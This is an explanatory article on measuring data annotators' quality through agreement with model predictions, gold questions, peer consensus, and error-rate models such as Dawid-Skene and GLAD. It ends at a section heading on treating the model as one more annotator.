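# Scoring annotator quality by agreement with model predictions

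## What an annotator quality score is and why a model is used to compute it

An annotator is a person paid to label, rate or compare items, usually to train or test a machine learning model. An annotator quality score is a number meant to show how good that person's labels are. Companies that buy or sell labelled data use these scores to decide whose work to trust, check or sometimes stop buying. One cheap way to compute a score is to run a model on the same items and count how often its answers match the annotator's. A model-agreement score is one that rises with that count, or with how often the annotator matches a consensus that includes the model's answers.

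### What annotators do

Much annotation is classification. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, annotators answered two yes-or-no questions about each German comment, and the two answers determined whether it counted as anti-immigrant. Other annotators grade items on a scale. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries that annotators had scored from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether each summary stuck to the article.

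For chatbots, the annotator's usual task is to read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The records of these choices are called preference data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers commonly reduce the scale to a plain choice before training, leaving a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers want this data because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

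From these records developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. Training makes the recorded choices more probable by adjusting the reward model to reduce a penalty of $-\log P$ for each pair. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, $P$ is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If an inattentive annotator had clicked the other response, the same scores would give a $P$ of 0.12 and a penalty of 2.13, and training would lower the better response's score and raise the worse one's. Developers then train the language model to write responses that get high rewards,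 so systematic errors in the labels can carry over to the language model.

Lambert points out that a chosen response was only preferred to the alternative on offer, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference labels as judgments made under time pressure and with ambiguous material, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. Anyone who scores annotators on preference data therefore has to work with labels that may be wrong or open to dispute.

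### Why buyers score annotators

Labels are expensive and some of them are bad. Lambert estimates that a small preference-data contract, with about six weeks of deliveries, costs roughly half a million dollars, and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early batches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. They blame exhaustion and lack of expertise more than bad intent, but they also expect unmonitored annotators to start answering randomly to save effort. Fraud happens too. HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*, the manual for a labelling tool, lists suspected automation as one reason for a manager to pause an annotator. Labels given without attention to the item, whether random, fixed or automated, are called spam.

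The obvious remedy is to check the work by hand. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark built on video, the researchers inspected a random 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different annotator if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. This is manageable for a research project but harder at industrial scale. Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully attentive annotator from one who answers a tenth or a fifth of the items at random. Even under generous assumptions, it took 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of four preference datasets. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean redoing 10% to 50% of them, and a company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

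Those three datasets require so many checks because most of their pairs are close calls. Attentive annotators split almost as evenly on close calls as annotators who choose at random, so each inspected label gives little information about whether an annotator is attentive. The fourth dataset requires far fewer checks because the better response is clear in most pairs.

Simpler signs can also reveal inattention. *UniSRM* (2026), a project on reward models for speech, excluded annotators who consistently failed gold questions (items with an answer fixed in advance), finished extremely fast or always selected the left-hand item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks.

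Attention checks can wrongly exclude a good annotator or miss a poor one. In its qualification round, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* excluded one candidate who got two of three attention checks right, below the 80% pass mark, over what may have been a single slip. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), citing earlier work on types of annotator, notes that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocuous reasons. Another candidate in the qualification round passed the checks but was excluded solely for hardly agreeing with the other annotators on one of the two questions.

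### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sources give the same label. If an annotator and a model both label 50 items and match on 35, percent agreement is 70%.

Two sources can agree often by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a model marks 10 of 100 comments as hateful. Annotator A also marks 10, including 6 that the model marked. A and the model agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither marked, so their percent agreement is 92%. Annotator B, who clicks "not hateful" 100 times without reading the comments, gets 90%.

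Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if both sources kept their label frequencies but assigned the labels independently of each other:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A and the model each mark 10% as hateful, so $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. For B, $p_e$ is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.90, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. In the TikTok study, the candidate who passed the attention checks but was still dropped had an average kappa of 0.13 with the others.

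One weakness of kappa is that a few items can change it a lot when one label is rare. If one of A's six matching marks had been on a different comment, percent agreement would fall from 92% to 90%, and kappa from 0.56 to 0.44. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) encountered this problem with real texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. All three are PhD students, and they independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts in those studies, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two coders, was below 0.45.

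### What to compare an annotator with

An agreement score compares an annotator's label with a human gold answer, the labels of other annotators who saw the same item, or a model's prediction. Label Studio shows managers all three comparisons for each annotator. HumanSignal's *The operational infrastructure for high quality models* promotes the comparison with model predictions as a way "to catch drift and bias", which could refer to drift in either the annotator or the model.

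A model can provide a comparison for labels that cannot be checked in other ways. Gold answers exist only for items that somebody prepared, and an item that only one person labelled has no other labels to compare. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) presents a method designed for data with many single-label items. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labels, predicts each item with a copy of the classifier not trained on that item, and combines those predictions with the annotators' labels. Because the classifier has learned from similar items, it yields a prediction even for an item with only one label. This adds little work, since any classifier can be used.

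Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* demonstrates the method on invented data, with 50 annotators who each label about a tenth of 300 items. Five of the annotators are much noisier than the rest by design, and the method ranks those five lowest. Its consensus labels (one label per item, after combining the sources) are 98% correct, compared with 86% for a majority vote. This is an easy case because every item has one true answer and the bad annotators make their mistakes at random.

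A large language model needs no training labels, only the instructions that the annotators got, and recent models are good enough to consider using. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the codebooks they had used themselves. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed best, alpha among the humans averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest reached an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the human coders considerably less than recent models did. When labels come from crowd workers, the model's answer may well be closer to a careful person's than the crowd worker's label is.

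### What a disagreement can mean

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* includes a comment that reads, in English, "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a German far-right party). Four of six annotators labeled the comment anti-immigrant, as did a GPT model, and the other two said it was not. Those two may have skimmed the comment. They may be right, since the writer reports a party's position and the stated target is criminals. Or the comment may support both readings, with nothing in the instructions to settle which one counts. Disagreeing with the model lowers their agreement scores by the same amount in each case, so the scores can't show why they disagreed.

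Nakamura and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in evaluating models, where researchers have long counted every mismatch with a human label as the model's error. Their results suggest that unclear items account for many of these mismatches. On the seven higher-agreement tasks, the models' average agreement with one human coder was about 0.89 when the other two coders agreed with each other, and about 0.66 when those two split. For one task, they also rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the same three people on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Quality scores computed before the rewrite would have penalized the coders for disagreement caused by the instructions.

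How much a mismatch counts against the human label also depends on which models disagree with it. Atasoy and colleagues took two sets of summaries that experts had already labelled and had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for statements that the article did not support. They sent conflicts to two human reviewers for adjudication, in which qualified people decide which answers to a disputed item are acceptable. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed, they sided with it in 1 of 12 and 3 of 10. The reviewers could read the models' reasons but had only labels from the experts, which probably tilted the results toward the models. This can hardly explain the gap, because GPT-5 Mini gave reasons in both situations.

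Adjudication can also show what kind of disagreement occurred, which a score alone does not. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, used adjudication to find out whether an annotator had missed information, chosen the wrong label or simply disagreed with the others.

### Three uses of the same signal

People may respond to a disagreement by correcting the label, sending the item to a reviewer, or taking action on the annotator, such as a bonus, a warning or removal from the project. Software often provides the information for all three at once. For example, one call to Cleanlab's function returns improved consensus labels, a quality score for each item to help choose what to recheck, and a table of annotators listed worst first.

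The three uses need different amounts of evidence. In the example above, 15 of the 21 labels were wrong. That rate is excellent for picking items to review, because a reviewer who opens all 21 finds 15 to fix. It is a good deal worse for automatic correction, because overwriting all 21 labels would introduce 6 wrong ones. For judging a person, a single mismatch is very weak evidence. A mismatch rate over many items is stronger evidence, but only if the mismatches come from carelessness. An annotator who gets harder items, or who consistently reads a certain kind of comment differently from the model, will keep disagreeing for the same reason, so more data will make that person's score more precise but not fairer.

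Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A needless review wastes a few minutes, and a wrong correction spoils one label. A false flag, which marks a careful annotator as low quality, can take away that person's income, and the buyer loses every label the annotator would have given later, including the ones where the annotator would have been right and the model wrong.

Some products keep the uses separate. *The Consensus Stage*, a feature V7 has since deprecated in its labelling tool, sent an item to a reviewer when annotators and the model disagreed. Label Studio displays each annotator's agreement with the model, but according to HumanSignal, it automatically pauses annotators based on their agreement with ground truth or an acceptance score from human review. A manager can still check an annotator's agreement with the model and pause them manually.

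## Choosing what to compare annotators with: human gold questions, peer consensus or model answers

Label Studio's automatic pause relies on "ground truth", which HumanSignal's *Ground truth annotations* defines as a verified annotation that serves as the correct answer for an item. A user marks an annotation as ground truth by clicking a star next to it, and the software then scores people and models against it, even if it is wrong.

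Reference answers can be wrong whether they come from an expert, other annotators or a model, and the choice of source affects which careful annotators are scored too low because of the errors.

### How gold questions work

Gold questions were the most common form of quality control in crowdsourcing when Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) examined their weaknesses in *All That Glitters is Gold*. Appen, a data-labelling company, runs a typical system. The buyer picks items from the project's data and enters the correct answer to each, with a reason. According to Appen's *Guide to Test Questions in Quality Flow*, annotators start with a quiz of only gold questions. Those who pass move on to real work, where more gold questions appear at an interval the buyer sets. If an annotator's accuracy on gold questions falls below the buyer's threshold, the platform removes them from the job. According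 to Appen's *Quality Management*, it also replaces their labels with those of annotators who stayed above the threshold.

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold questions per job, because each annotator can see a gold question only once and, by default, has to stop working when there are none left. Gold questions should look like ordinary items, and anyone who follows the instructions should be able to answer them. If an item leaves room for judgment, the buyer can accept more than one answer, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet. Appen also advises balancing the answers, because if 90% of the gold answers are "no", an annotator who always clicks "no" scores 90%.

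The share of gold questions varies. *How to check Tolokers*, a guide from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, sets a minimum of 1% of all items. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, each task an annotator received had a 10% chance of being a gold question, and the researchers blocked annotators for wrong answers.

Gold answers can be wrong. Appen lets annotators contest a gold question, and it pauses a job automatically if too many of them miss and contest gold questions. When the buyer corrects or disables a question, everyone who failed it gets a new score, and people the platform had removed can come back. This protects careful annotators reasonably well, but only if they know which questions were gold. Buyers can also hide the answers to stop annotators from sharing them, and then annotators never learn that they were given a gold question, so they can hardly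 contest it.

The main drawback of gold questions is their cost. Buyers pay annotators for answers that add nothing to the dataset, and they need skilled people to write the gold answers. Checco and colleagues cite an estimate that the labour for one kind of gold costs more than four times the minimum wage. On that basis, they calculate that raising the share of gold in a job from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the labelling. Many buyers therefore write a small set and reuse it. CVAT, which makes an image-labelling tool, promotes this reuse as a feature, saying that a project can repeat 100 checked images to reach 5% to 10% coverage with no further expert work.

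### Programmatic gold

Oleson and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get new gold questions in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). They audited earlier annotations to find out which mistakes annotators make, then automatically inserted errors of those kinds into data they knew to be correct. For example, if annotators have to confirm that a shop's listing shows the right phone number, the program takes a listing that earlier checks confirmed and changes the number. The right answer is then "wrong number", and the program can make thousands more items this way. The items also test for the mistakes that matter to the buyer.

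The method works only if the change produces an error. Language models can now insert much subtler errors than a changed phone number, and they mostly succeed. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models find mistakes in scientific papers, models inserted the mistakes and people checked a sample. The checkers accepted 57 of 59 errors from GPT-5 and 53 of 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a gold set for annotators had the same rejection rates, 3% to 10% of its questions would penalize people who correctly find nothing wrong.

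### How annotators can recognize gold

Annotators can also identify the questions in a small gold set by pooling what they have seen and counting how many of them saw each item. An ordinary item that needs labels from three people is not shown again after the third, while a gold question keeps being shown to new annotators.

Checco and colleagues built a system that helps annotators spot gold questions. A browser plug-in removes identifying details from each page, turns every item into a short fingerprint and sends the fingerprints to a shared server. The server counts how often each fingerprint has appeared and fits two overlapping bell curves to the counts, one for ordinary items and one for gold. Once two curves fit better than one, the plug-in shows each annotator how likely each item is to be gold. The annotator can then answer the likely gold carefully and put little effort into the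 rest.

The researchers tested the attack by simulation, using logs from two real jobs in which people sorted sentences by policy area. In the larger job, with 230 annotators and gold at 4.3% of the questions, colluding annotators had to answer only about half the items on a page, and their accuracy on gold fell by 4%. In the other job, they had to answer only two items in ten once the gold or the number of labels per item was reduced. Average accuracy stayed above the 70% cut-off for removal throughout. The simulation assumes that everyone colludes. The attack still works with fewer participants, but more of the job has to pass before the server can identify the gold.

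Programmatic gold is only a partial defence, because near-identical items have near-identical fingerprints. An arithmetic question with different digits still counts as the same question. To escape detection, the generated items have to differ a good deal from one another, which takes more design work. Checco and colleagues also consider penalizing people who answer too fast, but this would penalize honest, quick annotators too. They are more hopeful about keeping the same annotators for longer, since a job with fewer people repeats its gold less often.

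### Peer consensus

Comparing annotators with each other requires no prepared answers. In its guide, Toloka presents majority vote as the option for buyers who can't keep adding new gold questions. In another post, it suggests combining accuracy on gold questions with agreement with the majority to stay within a quality-control budget. Statistical methods can improve on a simple majority vote by giving better annotators more weight.

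Peers' answers can also be used to create gold questions. Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes choosing gold questions from items that annotators have already answered, based on their responses and their accuracy. The system later drops questions that are old or too subjective. This takes little extra work, but if most annotators made the same mistake on an item, that mistake becomes the official answer, and annotators who answer correctly are marked wrong.

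When only two people have labelled an item, peer comparison can't show who is at fault. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports on two rounds of human annotation that scored the same English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations. Agreement between the rounds was close to zero or negative, but Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. The researchers took this as a sign that one round had problems and recommended using models to flag such rounds for investigation. Treating the model's result as a reason to investigate, rather than as proof, seems right because the model could share a bias with the round it agreed with.

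*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a large collection of labelled web pages, reports a related result. Six people labelled 1,150 documents, with three people on each half. Each person agreed more with two large language models than with the other people, and the researchers used this to justify models as the reference. This could happen if the models were more accurate than the people. Suppose two annotators each get 80% of yes-or-no items right and a model gets 90%, all with independent errors. The annotators agree with each other on 68% of the items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and with the model on 74%. But the same result would also appear if the models gave the most typical human answer, including typical mistakes.

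### Letting a reward model choose the gold

A model can also help create a few gold questions instead of judging every label. Gold questions are model-generated if a model selected them or supplied their answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for preference data. The team includes everyone who wrote *How Humans Help LLMs*.

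They want gold questions to have certain answers, and one of their models of annotator behaviour shows why. An annotator pays attention to a share $\theta$ of the items and guesses on the rest. If attentive people choose the official answer with probability $p$, this annotator chooses it with probability

$$\theta p + (1-\theta)\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \theta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Effort affects scores more the further $p$ is from 0.5. If $p$ is 0.5, everyone scores 50% regardless of effort, so the question is useless. If $p$ is 0.95, a fully attentive annotator scores 95% and one who pays attention half the time scores about 73%.

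Nobody knows $p$ for an unlabelled pair, so Liu and colleagues estimate it with a reward model. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the certainty of the item is

$$c = \left|\hat{P}(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the reward model's estimate. The value is 0 when the model is undecided and approaches 0.5 when it is sure. If the two responses' rewards differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.55 and a certainty of 0.05. If they differ by 5, the certainty is 0.49. Sorting by certainty therefore amounts to sorting by the size of the gap between the rewards.

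The buyer computes the certainty of every unlabelled item, sorts the items and takes the top few tens, or up to a hundred. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts can then remove unsuitable candidates. Because the items have no labels yet, the official answers also have to come from the model or the experts.

Reward models work only on pairs of responses, but other tasks allow a similar ranking. For its crowd experiment, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* sorted texts by how much ten language models disagreed on the label, measured by Gini impurity. For a yes-or-no question, this is 0 if all ten agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The texts with the lowest values would be natural candidates for gold questions, though finding them wasn't the purpose of the sorting.

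### How well the selection works

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on six preference datasets with the Skywork reward model. On most of them, the model's preference matched the recorded label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, well above its accuracy on all pairs. Two smaller reward models gave similar results, so certainty identifies items on which the model and the labels usually agree.

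The check is somewhat easier than it sounds. GPT-4, not people, labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that part measures one model's agreement with another. The researchers also removed ties from the Chatbot Arena data, and they removed pairs from a safety dataset when both responses were safe or both unsafe, which excluded many close calls. Even a 90% match would leave five disagreements between the model and the recorded label to resolve in a set of 50 gold questions.

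They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model had selected. The other 45 got the same two pairs with an added line that identified them as attention checks and named the response to select.

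The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of gold question | Annotators who passed | Annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Annotators who failed either type of question tended to do worse work. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model-selected questions distinguish good annotators better, but the evidence for this is thin. The gaps differ by about 4 points, less than a third of one question per person. If every answer is independent and half of each group passed, the most favourable split, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the difference could easily be luck.

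The instructed questions were also an odd standard for judging annotators. As printed in the paper, one told annotators to select a response that explains how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response. An annotator who failed that question may have been following the main instructions.

The researchers chose the seven scored pairs from those for which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9, rather than sampling ordinary work at random. This made the recorded answers more trustworthy, as they intended. But the experiment therefore shows only how gold questions predict performance on other items that a model predicts with high confidence, not how annotators did on hard pairs or on pairs the model gets wrong.

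### When the model is confidently wrong

The formula above also applies when the official answer is wrong. Suppose the reward model scores a fluent response with a serious factual error far above the alternative, and only 10% of attentive people would choose it. With $p$ at 0.1, a fully attentive annotator passes 10% of the time and someone who clicks at random passes 50% of the time, so more effort lowers the score. The people who pass are those who missed the error, those who guessed and got lucky, and perhaps those who have learned which responses the model scores highly.

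High certainty doesn't protect against such errors, because these are exactly the items on which the model is certain. If an error comes from a general bias, such as a preference for fluent prose, it may affect several gold questions. An annotator can still pass despite one bad question if the pass mark is lenient, but not if the rule requires a perfect score, as the bonus rule in the Prolific experiment does.

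Expert screening is a sensible answer to this, because checking 100 candidates takes far less work than checking every annotator's labels and only has to be done once. It works less well if the experts see the model's answer first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, found that GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed GPT's suggestions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and wrongly added labels.) Those reviewers were crowd workers, and experts may resist suggestions better, but a gold set that people only approved could still be closer to the model's answers than to the labels they would have chosen on their own.

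Adding a second model provides only a limited check. In the same study, Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unassisted annotators' labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's, so the two models agreed more with each other than with the annotators.

Even if experts remove every bad candidate question, they never see the items on which the model was unsure. If annotators differ mainly in how they handle specialist questions or subtle harms, a test of the model's easiest items won't reveal those differences. Liu and colleagues themselves say that gold questions should follow the same distribution as the ordinary items, so that people behave the same way on both. Choosing the items the model is most certain about keeps the format the same but changes the mix of difficulty.

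Easy items also fail to catch annotators who paste the question into a chatbot, because these annotators will almost always pass a gold question that a buyer chose because a model finds it obvious. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a deliberately simple attention check, while the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing machine-written answers.

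### Gold answers written by a model

Platforms mostly describe gold as human work, though their software doesn't enforce this. Kili Technology's *Honeypot overview* calls gold labels a trusted reference, but a project owner can upload one with only an item's identifier and an answer, which a model could have produced. Toloka's *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks* describes an earlier feature in which an algorithm selected the items and experienced annotators wrote the answers. This avoids wrong answers from the model, but the algorithm's selection of items remains a problem.

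Research on model-written tests suggests what can go wrong with model-written gold questions. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) examined school test questions that a model had generated and an automatic check had passed. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, agreed in rejecting 9.9% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 1.0% of the multiple-choice ones. Their most common complaint about the fill-in questions was an incomplete answer key. The rates are rough because no human expert confirmed them, but the difference makes sense, because a written question can have many correct answers and any that the model leaves out of the key will be marked wrong. Model-written gold is therefore much riskier for scoring annotators on free-text tasks than on tasks with a fixed set of labels.

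A whole test set can be invalid without anyone noticing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish test set that was meant to contain invented false answers. None of them was valid, as 81% were conversational filler and the rest were repeated text or short fragments. A majority vote of three LLM judges (language models that grade items in place of a person) still reached a factual accuracy of 0.962, which looks healthy. Larger samples or a replication would have used the same broken items and missed the fault, so somebody has to read the questions.

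### Comparing every label with a model's answer

A model can also answer all the items. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) used one this way for a dataset of British car adverts. Annotators matched phrases in each advert to options in the car's catalogue, choosing from about 16 candidates. The researchers first tested whether the model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was good enough. On 1,301 records, its kappa with the human annotators was 0.68, compared with 0.64 between two humans on a smaller set.

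They then had the model redo all 5,440 records and scored 44 annotator accounts. They had decided in advance to flag an account only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. No account met both conditions, because only 108 tasks had labels from two people. So they relied on the model alone and removed the two accounts that clearly agreed poorly with it, one with a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records and the other with a kappa of 0.23 on 24.

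Six records are far too few to judge an annotator by a score. The model's score was useful for deciding whose work to read, but the case for removing the two accounts rests on the manual review that followed. The researchers read every affected record and found that both accounts habitually selected bundles of unrelated options. One example linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

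After the researchers replaced the 30 records with the model's answers, kappa between humans and the model rose slightly, from 0.687 to 0.693. Removing the people who agreed least with the model was bound to raise this kappa. Agreement among the humans did not change.

The comparison also depended heavily on the kind of item. In the 1,301 records, the model's options exactly matched the annotator's 74% of the time when the annotator had selected one option, but only 14% of the time when they had selected four or more. An audit attributed most of these mismatches to the humans. Even so, an annotator who happened to get many adverts with bundled equipment would probably score worse than an equally careful colleague who got fewer.

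Toloka now has a model review every submission. Toloka's *LLM QA* describes an agent that reads the project's guidelines, checks one quality criterion at a time and returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unable to verify". Without the third option, the model would have to guess when the guidelines are unclear. On more than 300 submissions, senior reviewers agreed with 75.6% of the "Fail" verdicts, so about a quarter of those verdicts fell on work that the reviewers accepted. Toloka chose hard cases for this test, and the rate on ordinary work may be better. It accepts the false alarms because letting bad work through is worse than sending good work to a person for review. This is fair to annotators only if the person reviews the work before a "Fail" counts against them.

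The table compares the three references in their basic forms.

| Reference | Cost | Coverage | Typical error | Careful annotators it can penalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gold questions | High per question; reuse lowers the cost but makes gold easier to recognize | Only items that somebody prepared | A wrong or incomplete official answer | Those who give a valid answer that the author did not foresee |
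| Peer consensus | Extra labels for every shared item | Only items with several annotators | A mistake that most annotators share | A correct minority, or one good annotator among poor ones |
| Model answers | Low per item, plus human checks of the model | Every item the model can process; model-selected gold covers only what the model finds easy | A confident mistake that recurs across similar items | Those who notice what the model misses, or who get more of the items it handles badly |

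## Computing the score: from annotator error rates to classifier-weighted consensus

A simple agreement score treats the reference as correct and counts every mismatch as the annotator's error. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had methods that instead estimate the annotators' error rates and the right answers together. Newer methods add a model's predictions to the calculation, and how they add them determines the score of an annotator who disagrees.

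### Error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses measurement errors in patient records when the true answer is unknown. Its model gives each annotator a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the annotator might give. For hate speech, the table might show that an annotator correctly marks 80% of hateful comments and wrongly marks 5% of harmless comments as hateful.

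Anyone who knew the true labels could count the error rates, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the likely true labels. The method starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional true label.
2. For each annotator, count how often they gave each label to the items in each provisional class. These shares are the error rates.
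3. Use the error rates to compute the probability of every possible true label for each item.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the majority vote, and stop when the numbers settle.

This is an example of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{true label} = k) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j}$$

Here $p_k$ is how common label $k$ is overall, $y_j$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave, and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,y_j}$ is how often $j$ gives that label when the true label is $k$.

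Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whatever the true label, and both labels are equally common. The first annotator labels a comment "hateful" and the other two label it "not hateful". "Hateful" gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "not hateful" gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the probability that the comment is hateful is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%. The method can therefore choose the minority label. But the first annotator's 90% is estimated from how often they agree, on other items, with a consensus that began as a majority vote.

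The method needs a lot of labels. With ten classes, each annotator's table has 100 entries, and someone who labels 200 items supplies only about 20 labels per row. If every item has just one label, the method fails, because the "majority vote" is then the annotator's own label. Every annotator's estimated error rate starts at zero and stays there.

Dawid–Skene is still a standard baseline despite its age. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tests its approach against Dawid–Skene and several related methods, including MACE, which assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise.

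### Biased annotators and uninformative ones

A table of error rates is more useful than a single percentage because it can show what kind of mistakes somebody makes. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (2011), turn the table into a score for spam. For a yes-or-no question, let $\alpha$ be the share of true "yes" items that an annotator marks "yes", and $\beta$ the share of true "no" items marked "no". The score is

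$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$$

A spammer says "yes" equally often whatever the true label is, so $\alpha$ equals $1-\beta$ and the score is 0. A perfect annotator scores 1. The table below applies the formula to four invented annotators on a dataset where 10% of comments are hateful.

| Annotator | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.95 | 94.5% | 0.72 |
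| Always clicks "not hateful" | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Marks too many comments as hateful | 0.95 | 0.60 | 63.5% | 0.30 |
| Careful, but has the two buttons reversed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.5% | 0.72 |

Ranking by accuracy puts the person who never reads the comments second, while the spammer score puts that person last. The spammer score also gives full credit to the annotator who reverses the labels, because anyone who notices the reversal can flip them back. In a simulation with 500 items, Raykar and Yu's ranking placed all ten good annotators and all ten who reversed the labels above all ten spammers.

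This helps with consistent dissent, because someone who applies a stricter standard than everyone else looks biased but not careless. The score alone can't always distinguish the two. An annotator with an $\alpha$ of 0.70 and a $\beta$ of 0.95 gets a score of 0.42, and so does one with 0.825 on both. The first may be missing one particular type of hateful comment, while the second makes mistakes equally often on hateful and non-hateful comments. Reviewers should therefore look at the two rates as well as the score.

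The score also depends on how well the method has estimated the rates. Raykar and Yu recompute the score on 100 random resamples of the data and rank annotators by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval. This is a cautious way to choose whose labels to trust, but it lowers the rank of annotators who have given few labels, however good they are.

Another weakness of Dawid–Skene is that it ignores how hard the items are. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), address this with a method called GLAD. It gives each annotator an ability $a$ and each item an easiness $b$, and sets the chance of a correct label at

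$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-ab}}$$

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers the annotator's estimated ability less. Ability can also be negative, which again describes someone who reverses the labels.

In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues also had 20 annotators judge whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD matched the expert labels on 78% of the photographs and majority vote on 72%.

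GLAD should be fairer than plain agreement to annotators who are assigned the hard items. But it still gives each annotator a single ability score, and *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010) points out that annotators may know about different parts of the data. For example, a nurse may be the best annotator on medical questions and average on the rest.

### The model as one more annotator

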